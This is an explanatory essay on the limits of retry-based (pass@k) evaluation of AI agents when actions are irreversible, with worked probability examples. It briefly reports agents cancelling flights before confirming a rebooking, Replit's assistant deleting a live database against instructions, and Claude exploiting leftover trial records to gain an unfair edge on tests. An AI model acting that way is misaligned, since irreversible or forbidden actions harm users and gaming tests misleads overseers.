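# Irreversible tasks and the limits of retry-based evaluation of AI agents

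## What it means that an agent cannot try again

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, which are programs that read or change something outside the model, such as a database, a mailbox or a bank account. Researchers and developers measure an agent's capability by setting it tasks in a test environment. Many of these tests give the agent several tries at each task and count the task as solved if any try succeeds. This method suits work in which a failed try does little harm and can be discarded. Other work allows only one or a few tries, because the agent's actions cannot be undone or because a failure ends the task.

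### One task in two settings

In an invented example, a traveller with a seat on a morning flight asks an agent to cancel the booking and reserve a window seat on a later flight the same day. The agent can look up flights and free seats, check whether the fare allows changes, and cancel and make bookings. There are two later flights, at noon and 7 p.m., and only the second has a free window seat.

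An evaluator runs the agent on this task ten times in a sandbox, a closed test environment with a simulated airline whose database the evaluator controls. In three runs, the agent searches both flights, books the window seat on the seven o'clock flight and then cancels the morning flight. In the other seven, it cancels first, searches only the noon flight, finds no window seat and reports that it could not rebook. The evaluator resets the database before each run, so a booking lost in one run is restored for the next. If the test scores the best of ten tries, the task counts as solved.

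Now the agent that got full marks in the sandbox does the same job, with the same ability, for a real traveller with a real airline. It runs once, and if the sandbox is a fair guide, it has a seven in ten chance of cancelling the existing booking first. If it does, the morning seat goes back on sale and another passenger buys it. By the time the traveller replies to the agent's apology, the window seat at seven has gone as well. The agent can run again, but it would start with no booking, a higher fare and fewer available seats.

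Real models behave like this. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should. In it, leading models cancelled a flight, found that there was no suitable replacement, and only then told the user that the rebooking had failed.

An attempt, or run, is one try at a task, from its starting state to its end. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial". A reset restores the starting state exactly, so that one attempt has no effect on the next. A commit step is a tool call that changes the outside state. In the example, the cancellation and the booking are commit steps, while looking up seats and checking the fare are not. Liu and colleagues divide the 541 tools in their test environments similarly into 246 that look something up, 119 that verify a condition and 176 that commit. A selector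 is whatever picks the successful attempt out of several. In the sandbox it is a script that searches the airline's database for a window seat in the traveller's name; elsewhere it may be a suite of software tests, a proof checker, a person or another model.

### Degrees of irreversibility

An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo, or can undo only with a loss or delay that matters to the people affected. The definition includes the second case because many actions lie somewhere between harmless and final. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort agents' actions into four classes. Reading a file changes nothing. Creating a file can be reversed exactly by deleting it. Booking a ticket can't be reversed exactly if the airline keeps a cancellation fee, but the user may accept the result of cancelling, and Zhai and colleagues call such an action compensable.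 A settled payment has no remedy, or none without an unacceptable loss.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint from the Singapore company Two Much Labs, adds a class between compensable and irreversible actions, for those whose recovery needs a person, an outside process or an unbounded amount of effort. It also sets three conditions for exact restoration: the earlier state must have been recorded in full, whoever acted must already have the right to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The cancelled flight fails this test. The airline's records still show the old booking, but the agent has no power to reinstate it and another passenger now holds the seat.

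What repair costs, how long it takes and who pays for it vary a good deal from one action to another:

| Action | What repair consists of | How long it takes | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email to a customer | A correction; the customer has still read the first message | Minutes | The customer, and the sender's reputation |
| A payment to the wrong account | A refund, if the recipient or the bank cooperates | Days or weeks, sometimes never | The payer |
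| Deletion of a file without a backup | Redoing the work, where that is possible | As long as the work took | Whoever made the file or relies on it |
| Disclosure of a password | A new password, which stops further use; outsiders keep what they have already read | Minutes for the password, never for the rest | The people whose data it protected |
| Use of the last of a laboratory sample | Collecting a new sample, if the source still exists | Weeks, or never | The laboratory, and perhaps a patient |

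Researchers disagree about how to classify a sent email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable, since a correction can follow it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use its models, gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. Waghmare and Sufi classify every intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even where the sender can delete the stored message, because the readers still know what it said. Their strict rule is right for a confidential attachment, but if a message gives the wrong meeting room, a correction repairs nearly all the harm.

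Even within one scheme, grades are inconsistent. Sufi graded 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI assistant's proposals. Only 75 of the grades matched the project's own draft labels, and 67 were more severe. The differences depended partly on whether outsiders might observe a change and on who could carry out the recovery. A single reviewer who is also an author cannot settle which labels are correct, but the result suggests that a tool's name does not determine how reversible its use is.

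Undoing an action can also cause damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, an agent created a table and someone else then added a row to it. Removing the table returned the database to its starting state but also destroyed the other person's row. Resetting a sandbox doesn't cause this problem because nobody else is working in it.

### Three situations that look alike

Sometimes nobody can undo the action itself. An agent that has mailed a customer list to the wrong address can apologise, but it cannot take the list back. If such an action comes early in a long task, it also limits what the agent can do afterwards. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), which argues that agents should hold back when they lack grounds to act, therefore counts everything a wrong action leads to as part of its harm.

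In other cases the agent can undo its action but has lost the chance to do the task correctly. Suppose it books the wrong evening flight and gets a full refund within the hour, but by then the window seat on the right flight has sold. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) make the same distinction in *SecondChance*, their study of recovery from mistakes. They collected 129 errors that agents had made in three test environments and tried to establish whether each could be fixed. They demonstrated a fix for 57, proved that none was possible for 15, and left 57 as unknown. They caution that even a demonstrated fix does not show that the agent can still complete the whole task. For some errors they also looked for a closing point, meaning an action just before which they could demonstrate a correction and just after which they could prove that none was possible. Wherever they could locate one exactly,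 it was the mistaken action itself, so the agent had no chance to notice the error and correct it.

An agent may also have only a few attempts even when no single failure ends the task. Sometimes supplies are limited, as when a laboratory has three vials of a patient's tissue and can run an assay only three times. In other cases, earlier attempts affect later ones. A login page may lock after five wrong passwords, and a seller who has received one clumsy offer reads the next with more suspicion.

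### What best-of-k scoring takes for granted

Three measures recur in the literature. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks. Pass@k, also called a best-of-k score, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds. Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts at the same task succeed. The three are equal when k is 1. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, unless the agent always succeeds or always fails.

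A high k is useful for showing whether a model can ever produce a correct answer to a problem, as *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) explains. The traveller, however, needs to know what the next run will do. Using pass@k to forecast a user's result means assuming that the starting state returns before every attempt, that attempts do not affect one another, and that a selector finds the good attempt before any of them takes effect.

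Sandboxes are built to be reset. Outside them, software can often return an agent to a saved checkpoint, but this restores only the agent, not the world around it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, reports that a restored agent repeats its requests in slightly different words, so outside systems treat them as new and a payment can go out twice. Actions that nobody can undo break the assumption of a reset outright, and missed chances break it less visibly. Even if the agent puts back everything it touched, it cannot restore the time of day or the seats that other people have bought, whereas a sandbox resets those too.

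Keeping attempts separate takes care even in a laboratory. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the record of code changes left by earlier trials, and its guide warns that several trials can fail together because of the same memory shortage. Some systems link attempts on purpose. One procedure in *AgentRewind* (2026) resets the files and the model's context after a failure, then gives the next attempt a list of everything that has gone wrong so far. This is sensible engineering, but an attempt with notes on earlier failures no longer has the success rate of a first attempt. In live systems, linked attempts can do harm. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that, in simulated workflows, agents that simply retried after an ambiguous error message often repeated actions that had already succeeded.

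An attempt that puts someone on guard also breaks the assumption of independence, because the next attempt faces a more alert opponent. Attempts can be expensive and still be independent. A laboratory with three vials can reasonably use pass@3 if the runs are separate and it can tell which result is sound. The number of vials sets k, so a published score for ten or a hundred attempts is of no use to the laboratory.

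That leaves the selector, which has to choose correctly and do so before any attempt takes effect. Pass@k assumes that it never errs. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports that an automatic verifier of completed retail tasks rejected 83 of 137 wrong outcomes and 16 of 92 correct ones. Better verifiers would improve accuracy but not timing. A selector can choose among ten draft letters because none has been sent, but it can't choose among ten cancellations because each takes effect during its attempt, at the commit step. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes a practical distinction between settings where a person approves the agent's output before it takes effect, as with most coding assistants, and settings where the output is the final action.

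Part of best-of-k still works if somebody delays the commit step. The agent could look up flights ten times, draft ten plans and let a checker pick the best, but it would have only one attempt at carrying out the chosen plan.

### One attempt in name only

Of the three measures, pass@1 is the closest to what the traveller needs, but in a sandbox it is one attempt only in the sense that the agent runs once per task. Liu and colleagues ran each of their 526 tasks once per model, and a run that strands an imaginary traveller lowers the model's score by one task out of 526. The evaluator then sets up the next task from a clean state. Dokme and colleagues note that the standard benchmarks they build on all start from a clean state, so an agent never has to deal with the results of its earlier mistakes, although a deployed agent may have to.

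Pass@1 also doesn't measure the damage a failure causes. Rabanser and colleagues describe two hypothetical file-management agents that each succeed on 80% of tasks. One occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. No office would treat them as interchangeable. The average also doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks in every run or on different ones, which matters to anyone deciding which tasks not to give it.

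### Kinds of evidence

Given assumptions about how an agent's failures are distributed, researchers can calculate how far apart its pass@1, pass@k and pass^k can be, but they need measurements to test those assumptions. Benchmarks that repeat every task measure how much an agent's results vary between runs under the same conditions, but they always reset the environment between runs. Experiments on the commit step address irreversibility more directly. In a sandbox, researchers give the agent an action it cannot undo and record whether it checks first, goes ahead, or abstains, meaning that it declines to act or asks first when it lacks grounds to act. These experiments can isolate causes because the experimenter changes one thing at a time, but the agent's actions have no real consequences.

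Usage records come from outside the laboratory. Anthropic studied nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, which is good evidence of what people let agents do. But it examined each call without the sequence around it, and could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. Accident reports supply the detail that usage records lack. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Such a case proves that the failure can happen and shows the damage it can do, but it can't be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody has counted the comparable runs that ended well.

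## The arithmetic of many attempts and of one

Arithmetic alone shows how far apart one agent's scores can be. The formulas for pass@k and pass^k and the model of an unreliable selector come from published work. The results on terminal failure and costly failure do not, but they follow from elementary probability, as do the invented examples and the further calculations on published figures.

### From one probability to three scores

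Take a single task and let p be the probability that one attempt at it succeeds. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The probability that all k attempts succeed is

pass^k = p^k

*Beyond pass@1* (2026), which proposes reliability measures for long tasks, states that the second formula holds only if the attempts are independent and share the same p. The same is true of the first formula. In the invented example, the agent that rebooks flights has a p of 0.3. Its pass@10 is 97% and its pass^10 is about six in a million, while the traveller's chance of getting the window seat is 30%.

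*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used pass@k, the older of the two scores, to test Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, on 164 programming problems called HumanEval. The paper includes three of the problems, which one version of Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. At k = 100, the formula gives practically 100% for the first two and 39% for the third. A user who asked once would see the third problem solved one time in 200. The average over the three rises from 36% at k = 1 to 80% at k = 100.

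The choice of k also affects how developers set up a model. Chen and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how random the output is. For one small version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because variety helps when only one of a hundred tries has to be right. A developer who tunes an agent for its best-of-k score may therefore make its single attempts worse.

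*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to measure whether an agent handles the same request correctly however the conversation runs. In the benchmark, agents serve simulated retail and airline customers. The request and the database stay fixed between runs, and only the wording of the agent and the simulated customer varies. So p in τ-bench is a probability over variations in wording, and it does not cover a change in the airline's rules or a slower booking system. The paper also kept pass@1 as its main figure for comparing agents, which later advocates of pass^k tend not to mention.

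### Estimating the scores from a limited number of runs

An evaluator doesn't know p exactly, so they run the task n times, count c successes, and estimate pass@k and pass^k from n and c. The obvious method, called a plug-in estimator, substitutes c/n for p, but it is biased for k above 1.

An unbiased estimator is one whose average, over many repetitions of the whole evaluation, equals the true value. For both scores it works by counting groups of runs. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Of these groups, C(n − c, k) contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only successes. Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k as the share of groups with at least one success:

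1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as the share of groups in which every run succeeded:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If there are fewer than k failures, or fewer than k successes, the number on top of the fraction is zero.

*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with eight successes in ten runs and k = 8. There are 45 ways to choose eight runs out of ten. Only two runs failed, so every group of eight includes at least one success, and the estimate of pass@8 is 100%. Only one group contains all eight successes, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. The plug-in estimate of pass^8 is 0.8^8, or 16.8%.

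After eight successes in ten runs, the unbiased estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%, which is too low for an agent whose true p is 0.8. An unbiased estimator is right only on average. It gives 0 after seven or fewer successes, 2.2% after eight, 20% after nine and 100% after ten. For an agent with p = 0.8, weighting these estimates by how often they occur gives an average of 16.8%, the true value. The plug-in estimator averages 28.7%. Ten runs are too few to estimate pass^8 for one task precisely, whichever method the evaluator uses.

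Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain the upward bias in two ways. First, the plug-in estimate amounts to drawing k runs from the record and putting each one back before the next draw, so one lucky run can count several times, whereas each fresh attempt would have to succeed on its own. Second, p^k is convex, meaning its curve bends upwards, so overestimating p raises the result more than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

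The effect is large when k is close to n. Suppose p is 0.9 and both n and k are 20, so the true pass^20 is 12%. An evaluation with 18 successes estimates p exactly, and its plug-in estimate of pass^20 is also 12%. With 17 successes the estimate falls to 4%, with 19 it rises to 36%, and with 20 it is 100%. The average over all possible results is about 26%, more than double the true value. The unbiased estimator is cruder in any one evaluation, since with n = k it can only be 0 or 1, but its average is correct because it is 1 only when every run succeeds, which happens in 12% of evaluations.

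*Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), an explanatory article, and *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) define pass^k as (c/n)^k. This formula gives nearly the same result as the unbiased estimator when n is much larger than k. With 70 successes in 100 runs and k = 3, it gives 34.3%, while the unbiased estimator gives 33.9%. But *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business workflows, uses the formula with 20 runs and k = 20. It reports a pass^20 of 11.75% for GPT-5.2, although the model passed all 20 runs on only 44 of 507 tasks, or 8.7%. The same shortcut underestimates pass@k on average, because pass@k curves the opposite way from pass^k as a function of the success rate.

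### Two agents with the same average

The formulas apply to one task at a time, and a benchmark averages their results over many tasks. Two agents could each have a pass@1 of 50% on a large set of tasks but differ in how they reach it. The steady agent always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while the erratic agent has a 50% chance of solving any given task on each attempt.

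| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt (pass@1) | 50% | 50% |
| At least one success in eight attempts at the same task (pass@8) | 50% | 99.6% |
| Eight successes in eight attempts at the same task (pass^8) | 50% | 0.4% |
| Eight successes on eight different tasks, chosen at random | 0.4% | 0.4% |

An evaluator who put only the average, 0.5, into the formulas would get the erratic agent's scores for both agents. Milletarì and Kundu therefore compute each score task by task and average afterwards. Real agents lie between the two extremes. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had had a p of 0.61, the model's pass^8 would have been about 2%, so its success rate must have varied widely between tasks.

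Further training can also raise a model's average pass rate while barely changing its pass@20, as Milletarì and Kundu found when they compared a Qwen model before and after such training.

Neither pass@8 nor pass^8 correctly compares the two agents for a user who gets one attempt. The erratic agent scores nearly 1 on pass@8 and nearly 0 on pass^8, yet a user with a randomly chosen task has the same even chance of success with both agents. Several writers nevertheless recommend pass^k for this purpose. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposal for a common evaluation format, correctly warns that pass@k is misleading for agents in production. It then argues that pass^k is the appropriate score because such agents must work on the first attempt without supervision. This conclusion does not follow, because the probability of success on the first attempt is p, and p^k is lower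 than p whenever k is above 1 and p lies between 0 and 1.

The protocol illustrates the point with an agent that scores 97% on pass@3 and about 34% on pass^3, and presents these scores as an empirical result. The two formulas give exactly these values for p = 0.7, and *Pass@k vs Pass^k* uses the same pair for an invented agent that rebooks flights. Such an agent would serve 70% of its customers correctly on the first attempt, a rate that a customer would not see in either score.

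A better argument for pass^k is that an airline handling thousands of requests cares about long runs without a failure. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* gives the example of three rebooking requests in a row. The right figure for that is p^3 if the requests are alike, but not if they differ. In the last row of the table, the steady agent has a 0.4% chance of getting through eight different customers without a mistake, although its pass^8 is 50%. Pass^k measures repeated success on the same task, which few customers need.

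*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes pass^k as a pessimistic bound and pass@1 as the pooled estimate of first-attempt success. For any k, pass@1 lies between pass^k and pass@k, though often far from the midpoint. The paper also criticizes the many studies that take pass@1 from a single run or do not state how many runs they used. The bounds can be useful even with only three runs. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, one model had a pass^3 of 31% and a pass@3 of 54% on a group of 48 tasks. The tasks that account for the difference each had one or two successes in three runs, which places pass@1 between 39% and 47%. *DMAIC-Bench* cautions that the ratio of pass^3 to pass@3 gives no information about bias at k = 1, because the two scores count different events.

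Even an exact pass@1 is not enough to decide whether to let an agent act once. The decision depends on p for the task at hand, how much harm a failure would do, and whether anybody can foresee the failure. To see why foresight matters, suppose a success is worth £1 and a failure costs £3. Over 100 tasks, either agent gains £50 and loses £150 on average, a net loss of £100. But an operator who can tell in advance which tasks the steady agent solves can give it only those and gain £50. The operator can't sort the erratic agent's tasks this way, because they all have the same p, and so does best not to use that agent.

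Rabanser and colleagues likewise object that a single success figure leaves out whether agents fail predictably. Foresight has two parts, calibration and discrimination, which is the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures. An agent that reports 50% confidence on every task and succeeds on half of them is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone choose tasks because they don't discriminate. Princeton University reports in its findings on agent reliability that calibration has improved noticeably in recent leading models while discrimination has stagnated.

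### When a failure can end the task

Standard pass@k has two outcomes per attempt, but a task that a failure can end requires a third. Let an attempt succeed with probability p, fail but leave the task possible with probability r, and fail terminally with probability d, so that p + r + d = 1. Assume these probabilities are the same for every attempt that takes place.

The agent succeeds at the first attempt with probability p. It reaches a second attempt only if the first failed recoverably, so the probability that it succeeds at the second is rp. For the third it is r²p, and so on. The sum over k attempts is a geometric series:

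probability of success within k attempts = p(1 − r^k) / (1 − r)

As k grows, r^k shrinks towards zero. Since 1 − r equals p + d, the probability tends to

p / (p + d)

Unlike p^k and r^k, this limit does not depend on k. Even with unlimited attempts, the agent fails with probability d/(p + d).

Suppose an agent tries to repair the only copy of a damaged database. In each attempt it repairs the database with probability 0.3, leaves it unchanged with probability 0.65, and destroys it with probability 0.05. An evaluator tests the same agent in a sandbox, where destroying the database counts the same as any other failed run.

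| Attempts allowed | Success in a sandbox with resets | Success where a destroyed database stays destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 49.5% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 75.8% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 84.6% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 85.7% |

The limit is 0.3/0.35, or 86%. The two columns agree for a single attempt, so a sandbox correctly measures the success rate of one attempt even if it resets afterwards. The columns diverge as k grows. At k = 20, the sandbox figure implies one failure in about 1,250 databases, but in reality the agent would destroy one in seven.

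Terminal failure can also reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose a bolder agent repairs the database with probability 0.6, leaves it alone with probability 0.1 and destroys it with probability 0.3. Its pass@1 is twice that of the first agent, and both score above 99.9% in the sandbox at k = 20. With the real database, the first agent is more likely to succeed if each is allowed at least four attempts. At four, the probabilities are 70% for the first agent and 67% for the bolder one, and with more attempts they approach 86% and 67%. A benchmark that records only success and failure can't detect this reversal because it doesn't separate r from d.

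The assumption of constant probabilities is convenient but will often be false. The real figure falls below the formula's result if each recoverable failure leaves the database slightly worse, and may rise above it if the agent learns something useful from the failure.

### When every failure costs something

Many failures leave the task possible but cost money. Suppose a success is worth V, each failure costs L, and the agent makes up to k attempts, stopping once it succeeds. This model assumes that the attempts are independent, that each has the same probability p of success, that somebody recognises a success at once, and that V and L stay constant.

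Each attempt that takes place is then the same gamble. It brings V with probability p and costs L with probability 1 − p, so on average it is worth pV − (1 − p)L. The first attempt always takes place, the second with probability 1 − p, the third with probability (1 − p)², and the expected number of attempts comes to (1 − (1 − p)^k)/p. Multiplying the two gives the expected value of the whole procedure:

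(1 − (1 − p)^k) × (V − L(1 − p)/p)

The first factor is pass@k, and it is positive whenever p is. The second factor decides whether the result is a gain or a loss, and it does not contain k. So if a task is not worth one attempt, permission to retry cannot make it worthwhile. The break-even point, where the second factor is zero, is

p = L / (V + L)

If a failure does as much harm as a success does good, the agent needs a success probability p of at least 50% to break even on average. If the harm is nine times the benefit, p must be at least 90%, and if it is 99 times the benefit, at least 99%.

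Suppose an agent orders made-to-measure blinds from a customer's photographs. A blind that fits is worth £100 more to the customer than its price, and one that does not fit loses the customer £400, since the supplier takes no returns. The customer breaks even on average if 80% of orders fit. An agent whose orders fit with probability p = 0.7 loses £50 on average if it orders once. If it may order up to three times, stopping when a blind fits, the customer gets a blind that fits in 97% of cases, but the average loss rises to about £69.50. Retries increase the size of an average gain or loss but do not turn one into the other. If a failed order loses only £100, the break-even point is 50%, and the same agent gains £40 on average with one attempt and about £55.60 with up to three.

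V is the difference in value between success and leaving the task alone, so it should include any harm from leaving the task alone. If the customer's windows face a busy street and must have blinds by Monday, that harm raises V and lowers the break-even point.

The rule still holds when tasks differ in difficulty and a failure is evidence that the task is a hard one. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability 0.9 on half of the tasks and 0.3 on the other half, and nobody knows beforehand which are which. The first attempt at a random task succeeds with probability 0.6. After a failure, the chance that the task is an easy one drops from 50% to 12.5%, and the second attempt succeeds with probability 0.375. If the break-even point is 50%, the first attempt is worth making but the second is not. Retries succeed less often than the formula implies, so a task that isn't worth a first attempt still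 isn't worth a series of attempts.

The rule assumes that attempts are independent, so it can fail when an agent learns from its mistakes. An agent that finds out from the first bad blind how it misread the photographs may have a p of 0.95 on the next order. A first attempt with a negative expected value can then be worth making because it improves later ones.

The same reasoning applies when a terminal failure causes a loss D and recoverable failures cause none. Each attempt is then worth pV − dD on average, and k again does not affect the sign. The cautious repair agent, with p = 0.3 and d = 0.05, is worth using as long as the loss from losing the database is less than six times the value of repairing it. For the bold agent, the loss must be less than twice that value.

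### When the selector makes mistakes

The discussion so far has assumed that someone can recognise a successful attempt. Chen and colleagues tested selection both with and without an oracle, their term for a selector that has access to the unit tests. A version of Codex with additional training solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem and the unit tests to select among them, it solved 77.5%. When samples were selected by the model's average confidence in their words instead, it solved 44.5%, so most of the gain from taking 100 samples depended on the oracle.

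Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, study what happens when a selector sometimes accepts a wrong answer and the program keeps generating attempts until the selector accepts one. Let t be the probability that the selector accepts a right attempt and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Any given attempt ends with a right answer accepted with probability pt, and with a wrong answer accepted with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise the selector rejects it and the next attempt starts in the same position. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

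pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

whichever attempt the acceptance falls on. This follows from the model of Stroebl and colleagues by Bayes' rule.

With p = 0.3, t = 1 and f = 0.1, the two terms are 0.3 and 0.07, so 81% of accepted answers are right. If the program may make ten attempts, the selector accepts an answer in 99% of cases. The user gets a right answer in 80% of cases and a wrong one in 19%. The same agent's pass@10 is 97%. More attempts cannot close this gap because they do not change the 81%. Only a lower f or a higher p or t can raise it. A proof checker that never accepts a false proof has an f of 0, so everything it accepts is right. If it also rejects some sound proofs, the only effect is that the program needs more attempts.

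The effect of a selector is easier to see in terms of odds. The odds that an accepted answer is right are the odds for a random attempt, p/(1 − p), multiplied by t/f. In the example, t/f is 10. The automatic verifier of retail tasks mentioned earlier has a t/f of only about 2, so it would raise the share of right outcomes from 40% to 58%.

The share of accepted answers that are right stays constant across attempts at one task. Over a mixture of tasks, it falls with each further attempt, because the selector has usually accepted something for the easy tasks early on and the hard ones remain. Stroebl and colleagues fitted a simple model to the results of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on HumanEval. In their fit, 58% of the tasks are easy, with p = 0.87, and 42% are hard, with p = 0.13. The unit tests accept every right solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. On these numbers, 84% of solutions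 accepted at the first attempt are right, 58% of those accepted at the second and 42% of those accepted at the third. With unlimited attempts, the share of all tasks with an accepted right solution rises from 56% after one attempt to 72%, and the share with an accepted wrong solution rises from 11% to 28%.

This limits how many attempts are useful, even if the attempts themselves take no resources. In the model of Stroebl and colleagues, the best number of attempts is three or fewer when accepting a wrong solution does between 0.7 and 2 times as much harm as a right one does good. When it does ten times as much, the best number is zero. They also tested this by generating 200 solutions to each HumanEval problem and checking those that passed the original tests against a much larger hidden set. When the harm was four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was at most five for each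 of the four language models they compared. In some model families, however, the share of wrong solutions grew slowly, and many more attempts were worthwhile when the harm was low. They could not explain this difference.

They also found that weaker models more often produced wrong solutions that passed the original tests. As a result, some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, no matter how many tries they had. They tested 2024 models on writing short functions, so the numbers may not hold for current agents, but the ceiling applies to any selector that sometimes accepts a wrong answer.

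A selector can still help with an irreversible action if the attempts are only drafts. Suppose 30% of the agent's rebooking plans are sound, and the agent carries out any plan without error. If it acts on its first plan, the tolerable loss under the break-even rule is 0.43 times V. If the selector with t = 1 and f = 0.1 first picks a plan, 81% of accepted plans are sound, and the tolerable loss rises to 4.3 times V. The selector multiplies the tolerable loss by t/f.

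## When the best of several attempts is the right score

A mathematician who wants to know whether a conjecture is true needs only one correct proof. If an agent fails nine times and succeeds on the tenth, the failures have only used computing time. Pass@10 is an accurate score here, provided that somebody can tell the correct proof from the other nine. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities use best-of-k scores for another reason, which is to learn how much a model could do for a person who is free to keep trying.

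### Proofs that a program can check

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested agents on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all unsolved in August 2026. For each conjecture, an agent had to prove either it or its negation in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A checker called Comparator accepted a submission only if it proved exactly the required statement using only permitted axioms. The agents had no network access, so a failed attempt changed nothing outside the test.

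In the official run, each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures and the other four models resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with more money per attempt. Over all attempts together, it resolved five:

| Conjecture (Erdős problem number) | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
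|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others, with two to five attempts each | 0 of 172 | – |

Every success on the three extra conjectures cost more than $300, so under the official limit the repeated attempts would have added nothing to the original two. The larger budgets, rather than the repeated attempts, may therefore explain the whole gain. One of the successes on problem 1 came from the official run, in which a pricing error had let the agent spend more than intended. Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score because it had cost $405.

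All the attempts together cost over $220,000, against roughly $20,000 for the official run. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, says in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that the pooled result is not a score, because the budgets, the agent's set-up and the number of attempts all varied. It reports the result anyway, because a solution to one of these problems matters to mathematicians however it was found. Both decisions are sound. Models can be compared only under equal conditions, and only GPT-6 Astra had the extra attempts, but the number of attempts doesn't change a proof's value to mathematicians.

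Adamczewski and Bloom estimate the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, based on $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate. That figure applies to someone who would accept a solution to any of the 68 problems. A solution to problem 74 would have cost under $300, while most of the others have not been solved in any number of attempts tried so far.

An older result on another set of problems of similar difficulty suggests that retries can add solutions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs and eight in the two runs combined, so it solved four of the eight in only one run. The runs used different set-ups, so chance may not account for all of the difference.

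Comparator comes close to a selector that never accepts a wrong answer, although people still have to check that the Lean statement matches the conjecture. It also rejects some correct mathematics, because an agent may find a valid argument but be unable to write it in Lean. Epoch AI reports that when an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. If the same gap in the library blocks every attempt, the score understates what the model can do, even at a high k.

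AI in general could solve more than five of the 68 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of them by 29 October 2026, many in a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

Software comes close to mathematics in this respect. A programmer can run ten attempts on ten copies of the code and keep one that passes the tests, although tests are rarely as strict as a proof checker.

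### One long attempt or ten short ones

Ten attempts usually cost about ten times as much as one, so a comparison of pass@10 with pass@1 is partly a comparison of budgets. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, removed this difference. They fixed the total number of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and calculated how six models would do if they spent it on one attempt or divided it equally among two, five or ten. At the largest budgets, the averages over the six models were:

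| Benchmark | Who or what grades an attempt | One long attempt | Best of ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | A model, using doctors' criteria | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | A model | 42% | 61% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | Software tests | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Software tests | 67% | 70% |
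| FrontierMath (mathematics) | A program that checks the answer | 63% | 65% |

The gain is largest for medical and expert questions, where a user would find it hardest to pick the right answer. Someone who asks ten times about chest pain gets ten answers and no answer key to check them against. McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback on correctness most realistic where a verifier already exists, as with code or formal proofs, and less realistic for open-ended expert questions.

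Another of their analyses supports the same conclusion. They let a model submit several answers within one attempt, without telling it which were right, and normally credited the best. When they credited only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. Scores fell most on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Scores did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution kept it. A small pilot suggested that another model could pick out good answers well enough to recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

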